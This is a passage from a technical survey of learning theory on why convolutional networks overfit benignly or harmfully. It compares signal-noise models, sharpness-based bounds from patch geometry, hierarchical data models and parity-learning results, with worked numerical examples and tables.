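The proofs need $n^2$ directions so that the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, which keeps the memorised examples from interfering with one another. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. Even if a whole image counts as one patch, $d$ is only 3,072, while Kou and colleagues need it to be above $n^2$, or 2.5 billion, before logarithmic factors. The theorem of Cao and colleagues for the cubic activation needs a $d$ of about $m^4n^4$.

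| Theorem | $d$ must exceed, up to constants and logarithms | For $n=50{,}000$ | Largest $n$ for $d=3{,}072$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, $q=3$ | $n^4$, times $m^4$ | $6\times10^{18}$, times $m^4$ | 7, for $m=1$ |
| Kou and colleagues | $n^2$ | $2.5\times10^9$ | 55 |
| Karhadkar, George and colleagues | $n$ | 50,000 | 3,072 |

An 8-by-8 colour patch contains 192 numbers, so the condition of Kou and colleagues allows only 13 images with patches of this size. Photographs also vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Liang and colleagues found that three directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10's 3-by-3 colour patches, which each contain 27 numbers.

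The predicted behaviour often occurs even when the conditions fail. For instance, the network of Kou and colleagues overfitted benignly with 20 examples and $d=100$. Part of the requirement on dimension is therefore a by-product of the proofs, and Karhadkar, George and colleagues removed much of it in 2024 for fully connected networks.

The older proofs allow for the worst-case interference of about $n/\sqrt d$ described earlier. For $n=1000$ and $d=4000$, that is about 16 times the response that an example has to its own noise vector. Karhadkar, George and colleagues instead bound the length of any weighted sum of the noise vectors. For the same $n$ and $d$ and noise vectors of length 1, random matrix theory shows that the length of $\sum_ic_i\xi_i$ is between about 0.5 and 1.5 times the length of the coefficient vector $c$, for every $c$. This bound needs only $d$ to be a constant multiple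 of $n$.

The rest of the argument compares the lengths of weight vectors. Let $n_w$ be the number of training examples with a wrong label, and scale the noise vectors to length 1, so that the length of the signal equals the SNR. A linear classifier that learns the signal and memorises only the wrongly labelled examples has a squared length of about $1/\mathrm{SNR}^2+n_w$, while one that memorises all the examples has a squared length of about $n$. For $n=1000$, $n_w=20$ and an SNR of 0.3, the squared lengths are about 31 and 1,000. Gradient descent with the hinge loss finds weights that are longer than the shortest classifier by at most a constant factor, so if that factor is modest, the network must have used the signal.

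They also prove a lower bound on the test error, which shows that the dimension affects the error itself and is not just a requirement of the proof. To fit the $n_w$ wrongly labelled training examples, the memorised noise must outweigh the signal on each one, so the noise part of the weights needs a length of at least about $\sqrt{n_w}$ times the signal response. On a new example, the response to fresh noise then has a standard deviation of at least about $\sqrt{n_w/d}$ times the signal response. A stronger signal does not change this ratio, because the noise part of the weights must grow with the signal to fit the wrong labels. The test error is therefore at least $\exp(-C\,d/n_w)$ for some constant $C$, and the upper bound has the same form.

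If $d$ and the number of wrong labels $n_w$ both grow in proportion to $n$, the test error does not tend to zero, but it can be very small. With $d=2n$ and a tenth of the labels wrong, $d/n_w$ is 20, and the signal response can be four or five standard deviations of the noise response. The theorem does not apply to the full CIFAR-10 dataset, which has more images than pixel values per image, because the proof requires a linear classifier that fits every label. It also assumes data from a Gaussian mixture rather than separate signal and noise patches.

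### Fixed dimension

In practice, the number of pixels stays the same when we collect more images. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* and regard it as often more realistic. They measure a function's smoothness by its Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of the function and its derivatives up to some order. For a range of these norms, they show that if a function fits noisy training data exactly, and its norm is within a constant factor of the smallest an exact fit can have, then its error stays above the optimum by a constant, however large $n$ becomes.

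In $d$ dimensions, $n$ random points lie about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. A smooth function that takes a wrong value at one training point stays wrong in a ball around it, whose radius is a fixed fraction $c$ of that distance. Each ball has a volume of about $c^d/n$, so if a tenth of the points are noisy, the balls cover about $0.1\,c^d$ of the space, however large $n$ is. By this rough estimate, high dimension helps because the covered fraction shrinks as $d$ grows. With $c=1/2$, the balls cover 2.5% of the space for $d=2$ and about one ten-millionth for $d=20$.

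Overfitting can also have an intermediate outcome, called tempered, in which the error stays above the optimum by a limited amount. A classic example is a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. If 10% of all labels are randomly wrong, it misclassifies about 18% of new examples when $n$ is large, against an optimum of 10%. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Kornowski and colleagues for two-layer ReLU networks with flipped labels. In that result, overfitting is benign when $d$ is above about $n^2\log n$ and only tempered in one dimension.

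Overfitting can nevertheless be benign in fixed dimension if the network is not smooth. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, prove this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere and the squared loss. A small fraction of the hidden units start with ordinary Gaussian weights, and each of the others starts with weights that make it active only on a tiny cap around a random point of the sphere. During training, the ordinary units learn the underlying function and the local units fit the remaining noise with narrow spikes. The caps are so much smaller than the distance between training points that the spikes hardly affect predictions on new inputs. The excess error and the training error both tend to zero as $n$ grows.

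This does not contradict the negative result, because a function with such narrow spikes is far from the smoothest exact fit. But on the sphere in three dimensions, with $n=1000$ and a failure probability of 0.1, the theorem's caps have a radius of about 0.00005. A random local unit is then active at a given training point with probability about one in two billion, so the network needs billions of units to fit each point separately. The analysis is also limited to the tangent-kernel regime, where the units do not learn features.

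Both fixed-dimension results concern general functions, without patches or a signal vector. They suggest that the benign overfitting of Kou and colleagues relies on high dimension to stop memorised noise from affecting predictions on new examples, and that ordinary networks on low-dimensional data would need another mechanism to overfit benignly.

### Classes that no single direction separates

In most versions of the signal-noise model, a linear classifier that knows $\mu$ does well. As an earlier section showed, summing the training inputs multiplied by their labels works under the same condition as the ReLU network. The model could therefore be too easy for us to learn anything about neural networks from it. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) replaces the signal with one on which every linear classifier fails.

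The data model uses two orthogonal vectors $a$ and $b$. The signal patch of an example with label +1 contains $a+b$ or $-(a+b)$, with equal probability, and that of an example with label −1 contains $a-b$ or $-(a-b)$. For example, if $a=(3,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$, the positive signals are $(3,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$ and the negative ones are $(3,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$. The label is +1 when the two coordinates have the same sign, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The other patch holds Gaussian noise orthogonal to $a$ and $b$, and each label is flipped with probability $p$.

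An input $x$ and its negative $-x$ are equally likely and have the same label. Any linear classifier gives them opposite predictions, so it is right exactly half the time. The adding rule fails too, because the contributions of $a+b$ and $-(a+b)$ cancel. A ReLU network can use one group of filters for each of the four signals, as the student network in the weak-to-strong example uses separate filters for $+\nu$ and $-\nu$.

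Theorem 3.2 of Meng, Zou and Cao gives the same bounds as the theorem of Kou and colleagues, apart from the constants. Overfitting is benign when $n\lVert\mu\rVert^4$ is well above $\sigma^4d$ and harmful when it is well below. Here $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is the length of the signal patch, which is the same for all four signals.

Each group of filters learns from about a quarter of the examples, rather than the half that each class had before, which changes only the constants. The theorem still requires $d$ to exceed $n^2$. Karhadkar, George and colleagues cite a 2024 proof for fully connected networks on XOR data that requires $d$ to exceed $n^5$.

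The theorem also requires the angle $\theta$ between $a+b$ and $a-b$ to have a cosine below 1/2. The cosine is zero if $a$ and $b$ have equal length, and 0.8 in the example with $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. A class +1 filter that responds to $u=a+b$ usually also responds to $v=a-b$ when the two are close. Examples of class −1 that contain $v$ then push it back. Ignoring flipped labels, the growth of its response to $u$ is proportional to

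$$\sum_{i:\,u}g_i-\cos\theta\sum_{i:\,v}g_i,$$

where the sums run over the examples that contain $u$ and $v$, and $g_i$ is the weight of an example in the update, as before. The proof shows that the $g_i$ of any two examples differ by at most a factor of about 2. If all the weights in the second sum were twice as large, the difference would be positive only for $\cos\theta<1/2$.

Meng, Zou and Cao have a second theorem for larger cosines, up to about $1-1/\sqrt n$. It relies on a more exact comparison. They approximate the $g_i$ by simpler quantities that are independent of one another, so that the sums over many examples hardly differ even if individual terms do. The price is that $d$ must exceed $n^3m^3\lVert\mu\rVert^2/\sigma^2$ and the benign condition becomes, up to logarithms,

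$$\lVert\mu\rVert^4(1-\cos\theta)^2\ge m^2\sigma^4d.$$

This condition does not depend on the number of examples $n$ because the theorem scales the initial weights with $n$, setting $\sigma_0$ to about $nm/(\sigma d)$. The random starting weights then produce a response of about $\sigma\sigma_0\sqrt d=nm/\sqrt d$ to fresh noise, and the learned response to the signal is about $n\lVert\mu\rVert^2(1-\cos\theta)/(\sigma^2d)$. The factor $n$ cancels in the ratio of the two responses, and squaring that ratio gives the condition. With smaller initial weights, the memorised noise would dominate the response to fresh noise and more examples would help again.

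Meng, Zou and Cao ran simulations with $\cos\theta=0.8$, 10% flipped labels and 40 filters per class. Test accuracy depended on $n$, $d$ and $\lVert\mu\rVert$ through $n\lVert\mu\rVert^4/(\sigma^4d)$, as the first theorem predicts, and lines of equal accuracy were straight when they plotted $n$ against $\sigma^4d/\lVert\mu\rVert^4$. The theorem doesn't cover these simulations, because it requires $\cos\theta<1/2$ and a higher dimension than they used ($d$ was at most 406, with up to 598 examples). The condition on $\cos\theta$ therefore seems to be needed only for the proof.

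Meng, Zou and Cao also compare their result informally with kernel methods on a related task, where the label is the product of two of the $d$ inputs. Kernel methods need more than about $d^2$ examples for that task. When $\lVert\mu\rVert=\sigma$, the convolutional network would need $n$ to be well above $d$. But the theorem assumes that $d$ is above $n^2$, so it does not cover this case.

The objection that the model is effectively a linear problem does not apply to the XOR version. That version does not help compare architectures, however, because a fully connected ReLU network can also separate the four signals.

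### A signal that fits the filter

The remaining simplifications concern how the network matches the data. All the signal-noise theorems above assume that the signal occupies whole patches and that the filter is exactly as long as a patch. Some versions allow many noise patches or several features, but none allows a signal to begin in the middle of one patch and end in the next.

If the earlier signal $\mu=(2,0,-1,2)$ starts one position late in a row of numbers that the network cuts into patches of four, it is split between the patches $(0,2,0,-1)$ and $(2,0,0,0)$. A filter equal to $\mu$ responds to them with −2 and 4, compared with 9 for an aligned signal. With four possible offsets, the network would have to learn several different fragments, and each would appear in only some of the examples.

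Practical convolutional networks avoid this by sliding the filter one position at a time, so one placement always matches the signal and gives 9. The other placements that overlap the signal give −2, −2 and 4 on either side. They contain fragments of the signal, which also enter the filter's updates whenever they activate it. Because of this, and because overlapping patches share noise, the proofs no longer apply without changes. Mori and Weber found a related difficulty, stalling with overlong filters.

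In *Initialization Matters*, Shang, Meng and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption of fixed output weights and train both layers of a ReLU convolutional network. They show that the initial size of the output weights determines how training proceeds. If it is large, the filters grow quickly while the output weights barely change, and training resembles the case with fixed weights. If it is small, the filters first grow until they reach a certain ratio to the output weights, and then both grow together at that ratio.

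A known property of ReLU units explains the two cases. If a filter $w$ has output weight $\alpha$, very small gradient steps leave the difference $\lVert w\rVert^2-\alpha^2$ unchanged. Suppose $w$ starts close to zero. If $\alpha$ starts at 1, it has grown only to 1.005 when the filter reaches length 0.1. If $\alpha$ starts at 0.01, it has grown tenfold by then, to about 0.1, and it stays nearly equal to the filter's length afterwards.

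The small case matters for the earlier results because a unit's output then grows with the square of its filter's length. Larger responses grow faster, as they do with the activation $\max(0,z)^2$, which Huang and colleagues chose to imitate a network with two trained layers. The race between signal and noise does not occur with a plain ReLU and fixed output weights, but it could return here. Shang, Meng and colleagues prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the test error for both cases. The boundary between benign and harmful overfitting depends on the initial scale as well as the SNR.

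Of the model's simplifications, the restriction to two-layer networks has changed least. Meng, Zou and Cao leave deeper networks to future work, as do Karhadkar, George and colleagues, and *When Does $\ell_2$-Boosting Overfit Benignly?* (2026) still describes the convolutional results as applying to two-layer models. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) analyses deep convolutional networks, and its predictions also hold for overlapping patches, but it uses hierarchical data rather than signal-noise data.

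One defence of the model is that a patch can represent the output of earlier layers, so that the model describes the last two layers of a deep network. This works only if the earlier layers have already learned to place the signal in one patch, separate from the noise. In a real network, the earlier layers learn to do this while the later layers are already fitting the labels.

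## Other explanations of the advantage of convolution

In the signal-noise model, convolution helps because one pattern determines the label and can appear anywhere among unrelated noise. Other theories don't assume such a pattern and instead explain the advantage by the geometry of small patches, by the way objects are built from parts, or by how hard it is for gradient descent to find the inputs that matter. The theories disagree about whether small filters or weight sharing matters more.

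### The limit that a step size places on the weights

Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate $\eta$ cannot settle where the loss curves too sharply. If the loss along some direction is $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, one step multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, so $\theta$ shrinks in magnitude only if the curvature $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.2$, this limit is 10. A curvature of 8 gives a factor of −0.6, so $\theta$ shrinks, while a curvature of 12 gives −1.4, so each step overshoots by more than the last.

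For a network, the relevant curvature is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that sharpness rises during training until it reaches $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, and that training does not diverge.

Liang, Singh and colleagues turn this limit into a bound on the weights of a sparsely connected network, one whose hidden units each see a small patch of the input. With $k$ patches, the network is

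$$f(x)=\sum_r v_r\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max(0,\,w_r\cdot x^{(j)}-b_r)+\beta.$$

Suppose that it fits its training data almost exactly under the squared loss. The sharpness is then at least the squared length of the average gradient of $f$ over the training examples. For one filter, let $P$ be the fraction of training patches that activate it and $\bar x$ the average of those patches. Let $\bar z$ be the average amount by which their responses exceed the threshold, after scaling the filter to length 1. The filter and its threshold contribute $v^2P^2(1+\lVert\bar x\rVert^2)$ to the squared length, and the output weight contributes $\lVert w\rVert^2P^2\bar z^2$. Because $A^2+B^2\ge2AB$, and because $\beta$ contributes 1, a sharpness of at most $2/\eta$ implies

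$$\sum_r |v_r|\,\lVert w_r\rVert\;P_r^2\,\bar z_r\sqrt{1+\lVert\bar x_r\rVert^2}\;\le\;\frac1\eta-\frac12.$$

If the training loss $L$ is not zero, the right-hand side gains a term $(R+1)\sqrt{2L}$, where $R$ bounds the length of the inputs.

The factor $P^2$ makes the limit strict for some filters and very loose for others. Other things being equal, a filter that responds to one patch in a thousand can have weights 250,000 times larger than one that responds to half of them. A network can therefore memorise a wrong label with almost no increase in sharpness if one of its filters responds only to a patch of that example.

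### Why concentrated patches are hard to memorise

A filter with a threshold splits the space of patches with a plane. It isolates a patch if that patch is on one side of the plane and all the others are on the other side. The half-space depth of a patch, the smallest fraction of the data on one side of any plane through it, measures how hard the patch is to isolate.

Every point on a sphere has depth zero, because a plane can cut it off from the rest. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) use this in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* to prove that a fully connected ReLU network with at most $n$ hidden units can fit any labels of size up to 1 on $n$ distinct points of a sphere, with a sharpness of at most $1+3/n$. This is far below a stability limit of 10, so stability doesn't rule out memorisation. When they trained a network on 50-dimensional inputs from a sphere, it fitted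 the label noise completely. With inputs on 20 lines instead, the error against the true function was 0.07, compared with 1.02 on the sphere.

Small patches of the same inputs, by contrast, cluster around the origin. If an input is uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in 400 dimensions, a patch of ten of its numbers typically has length $\sqrt{10/400}\approx0.16$. Because of this clustering, a plane that cuts off one patch usually cuts off many. For such inputs, Liang, Singh and colleagues bound the gap between the training loss and the expected loss on new data for every network that satisfies the stability limit. For a fixed patch size and a large input dimension, the bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/6}$. The theorem requires only boundedness of the labels. The rate is slow, since halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples, and the unspecified constant depends on the dimension.

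The geometry depends on the data and the architecture together. For example, a point on a sphere in three dimensions can be written as a row of nine numbers, with two zeros after each coordinate. A filter that reads three neighbouring numbers gets only patches such as $(0.6,0,0)$, which all lie on one line. A filter that reads every third number gets all three coordinates and can isolate the point.

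### Measurements on CIFAR-10

Three directions account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10's 3-by-3 patches, while Liang, Singh and colleagues found that whole images need more than 100. The patches also have greater half-space depth than whole images. The depth estimates use 512 random planes per point, which can only overestimate the true depth. The overestimate is probably larger for whole images because an isolating plane is harder to find in 3,072 dimensions, so the real difference may be larger than the measured one.

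They then trained a sparsely connected and a fully connected network, each with 1,024 hidden units, on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with noisy targets. The fully connected network fitted the noise. The sparsely connected network's training loss stopped falling near the noise level, and its error against the noiseless targets was much lower than the fully connected network's. The sharpness of both networks settled near the limit of 10. However, the targets came from a random convolutional network with the same patches as the sparsely connected network, plus Gaussian noise, rather than from image classes. This favours the sparsely connected network.

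Their counterexample removes the concentration. Each input consists of eight patches of ten numbers, with each patch drawn independently from the unit sphere. With 512 examples, the sparsely connected network fitted the noisy labels while its sharpness stayed near 10. Many of its filters had large weights but responded to very few patches. A matching theorem proves that a network with at most $n$ filters can fit all the labels within the stability limit if no patch is longer than 1 and every example with a nonzero label contains a patch of length 1 that occurs nowhere else in the dataset.

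### Patch geometry against the signal-noise model

The noise patches of the two-patch model resemble this counterexample because they are nearly orthogonal and almost equal in length, so a filter along one of them can isolate it. The stability bound therefore gives no useful guarantee in the setting where Kou and colleagues prove benign overfitting. The results disagree partly because the stability bound concerns the gap between training loss and expected loss. A network that fits noisy labels has zero training loss, but its expected loss on new noisy data cannot be zero, so the gap is large even if its predictions are nearly optimal.

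Patch geometry can explain why real images are harder to memorise than random inputs, which the two-patch model cannot, because its noise is independent in every direction. But the theory does not show what a network learns, or that it can fit the true labels. It also explains little about weight sharing, since Liang, Singh and colleagues prove the same limiting rate of $n^{-1/6}$ without it, whereas in the signal-noise model sharing weights reduces the number of examples needed. And the small Inception network of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 perfectly, so whatever makes these patches hard for a two-layer network to memorise does not prevent a deep network from memorising them.

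An experiment could separate the two accounts by changing the number of directions $d$ in which the noise patches vary, with the lengths of signal and noise fixed and some labels flipped. The theorem of Kou and colleagues uses the quantity $n\,d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4$. For $n=100$ and an SNR of 0.05, this is 0.002 for three directions and 625 for a million, which suggests that noise is more harmful when concentrated in a few directions, although the theorem does not cover as few as three. Patch geometry suggests the opposite, since a network cannot easily memorise noise that varies in only three directions. The experiment should measure the error on new examples, not the generalisation gap.

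### Features made of smaller features

Both of these accounts concern two-layer networks. Depth becomes important when the features in an image consist of smaller features, as a face consists of eyes and a mouth. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduces a model of this structure, the Random Hierarchy Model. It replaces the class label with one of $m$ possible strings of $s$ symbols, then replaces each symbol with $s$ lower-level symbols in the same way, and so on for $L$ levels. With $s=2$, $m=3$ and $L=2$, each class produces 27 different inputs of four symbols. Strings that can replace the same symbol are synonyms, and the label does not depend on which of them appears.

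Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, add empty space. At every level, each symbol sits at a random place among $s_0$ blanks, and blanks produce only blanks. Small shifts of a feature therefore leave the label unchanged, as they do in photographs. They trained convolutional and locally connected networks with $L$ layers, whose filters match the blocks of the data, and measured how many examples each needs for a test error of 10%. For $c$ classes, the results follow

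$$n_{\text{conv}}\approx C_1\,(s_0+1)^2\,c\,m^L,\qquad n_{\text{local}}\approx C_0\,(s_0+1)^L\,c\,m^L.$$

Both numbers grow exponentially with depth through $m^L$. The cost of the blanks differs, because it is quadratic in $s_0+1$ at any depth for the convolutional network but exponential in depth for the locally connected one. The following table uses ten classes, $m=4$ and $s_0=2$ and leaves out the factors $C_0$ and $C_1$. ($C_1$ is a constant, while $C_0$ itself grows roughly as $s^{L/2}$.)

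| Levels $L$ | Convolutional | Locally connected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| 3 | 5,760 | 17,280 |
| 4 | 23,040 | 207,360 |

Tomasini and Wyart explain the exponential factor with a counting argument. A weight in a locally connected network reads one input position, which holds a symbol in only one example out of $(s_0+1)^L$ and is otherwise blank. A convolutional filter reads many positions in each example, and the share of the input it reads does not depend on $L$. They have no explanation for the exponent 2. The formulas are based on measurements and this heuristic argument, not on a proof. The measurements for locally connected networks cover only two and three levels.

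Much as in the signal-noise model, weight sharing matters here because a network without it has to learn the same feature in many places. Without blanks, the number of training examples needed depends only mildly on the architecture, even for fully connected networks, provided they are deep enough. Hierarchy by itself therefore explains the advantage of depth better than that of convolution. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) reports a related experiment on training time. Locally connected networks learned the lowest level of the hierarchy in about as many steps as convolutional ones, but needed noticeably more steps for the higher levels.

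*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn the model without blanks from about $m^L$ examples. The proof trains the layers one at a time, each to predict the label from a single patch. Synonyms predict the label equally well, so the layer gives them almost the same output, which leaves the next layer a problem with one fewer level. Shallow networks are thought to need about $m^{s^L}$ examples, but this is still a conjecture supported by experiments. With $m=4$, $s=2$ and $L=4$, the two figures are 256 and about 4 billion.

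The hierarchical model also explains why, among common architectures trained on CIFAR-10, those with a lower test error are less sensitive to smooth deformations of the image. The signal-noise model does not explain this. In the experiments of Tomasini and Wyart, networks needed the same number of training examples to become insensitive to shifted features and swapped synonyms as they needed to learn the task. Tomasini and Wyart could not test the synonym result on photographs, because no established method swaps the small parts of a real image. The hierarchical model does not cover memorised noise, because its background is blank.

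The two models make different predictions if the training and test photographs are cut into squares and the squares are shuffled at random. In the signal-noise model the order of the patches carries no information, so accuracy should not change as long as the decisive part of the image fits into one square. In the hierarchical model the order of the parts matters, so accuracy should fall, and more so with smaller squares.

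### When the gradient carries almost no information

The signal-noise theorems of Lahoti and colleagues concern how many examples a network needs. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) describes a task on which a fully connected network fails even with unlimited data. Each input has $D$ random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label depends only on $h$ consecutive bits. Their position is the same in every example but unknown to the learner. In the hard case, the label is the product of those bits, called their parity.

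Reordering the inputs makes no difference to a fully connected network, so its first gradient is on average as large for $h$ consecutive bits as for any other set of $h$ bits. Each entry of the gradient is the correlation of the label with a fixed function of size at most 1. Parities of different sets are uncorrelated, so the squares of the function's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. Because there are so many sets, the average square is at most about $4\times10^{-22}$ for $D=1000$ and $h=10$, which makes a typical entry about $2\times10^{-11}$. Distinguishing such an entry from sampling error would take on the order of $10^{21}$ examples.

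A convolutional network with filters of length $h$ only has to distinguish the $2^h$ possible patterns in a window, or 1,024 for $h=10$. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz start each filter with random weights $\pm1/h$ and a threshold that makes it respond to exactly one pattern. With enough filters, every pattern has a filter that responds to it, and training the output weights, which are separate for each window, is enough to solve the task. They prove that gradient descent succeeds with a number of filters and steps polynomial in $D$ and $2^h$. The filters barely move during training, so the advantage does not come from feature learning. It does not come from weight sharing either, because the same argument works for locally connected networks.

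The fully connected network's training examples contain enough information to determine the parity. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), they form a system of linear equations modulo 2, which a computer can solve directly. Slightly more than 1,000 examples would normally be enough for 1,000 bits. The same source explains that methods that use only approximate averages over the data need exponentially many averages or exponentially small errors to learn an arbitrary parity. Gradient descent on large batches is close to such a method. Locality removes this obstacle when the window is short, but convolution does not remove it in general. Mori and Weber cite Kiani and colleagues, who proved similar lower bounds in 2024 for learning some classes of convolutional networks.

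Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested the idea on rows of MNIST digits, with the parity of the three middle digits as the label. The convolutional and locally connected networks did well at every row length, while the fully connected network did no better than chance on rows of 19 digits. The locally connected network did better than the convolutional one, which fits the earlier point that weight sharing helps little when the signal stays in one place. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits, the fully connected network did much better than the other two on short rows, and all three did poorly on long ones.

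The signal-noise model has no such barrier, because even the simple adding rule points towards the signal once there are enough data. The parity task shows that architecture can matter even when data are plentiful. But the task contains no noise and no moving object, and the theorem on vanishing gradients covers only the start of training. The theory also does not show that the labels of photographs behave like parities.

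Training fully connected networks on more and more photographs can test whether they are held back by too few examples or by a vanishing gradient. If they have too few examples, accuracy should keep rising as photographs are added, whereas a vanishing gradient would keep it near guessing. Bachmann and colleagues ran a version of this test in their pretraining experiment. Their fully connected network reached high accuracy, which favours the number of examples as the explanation for photographs.
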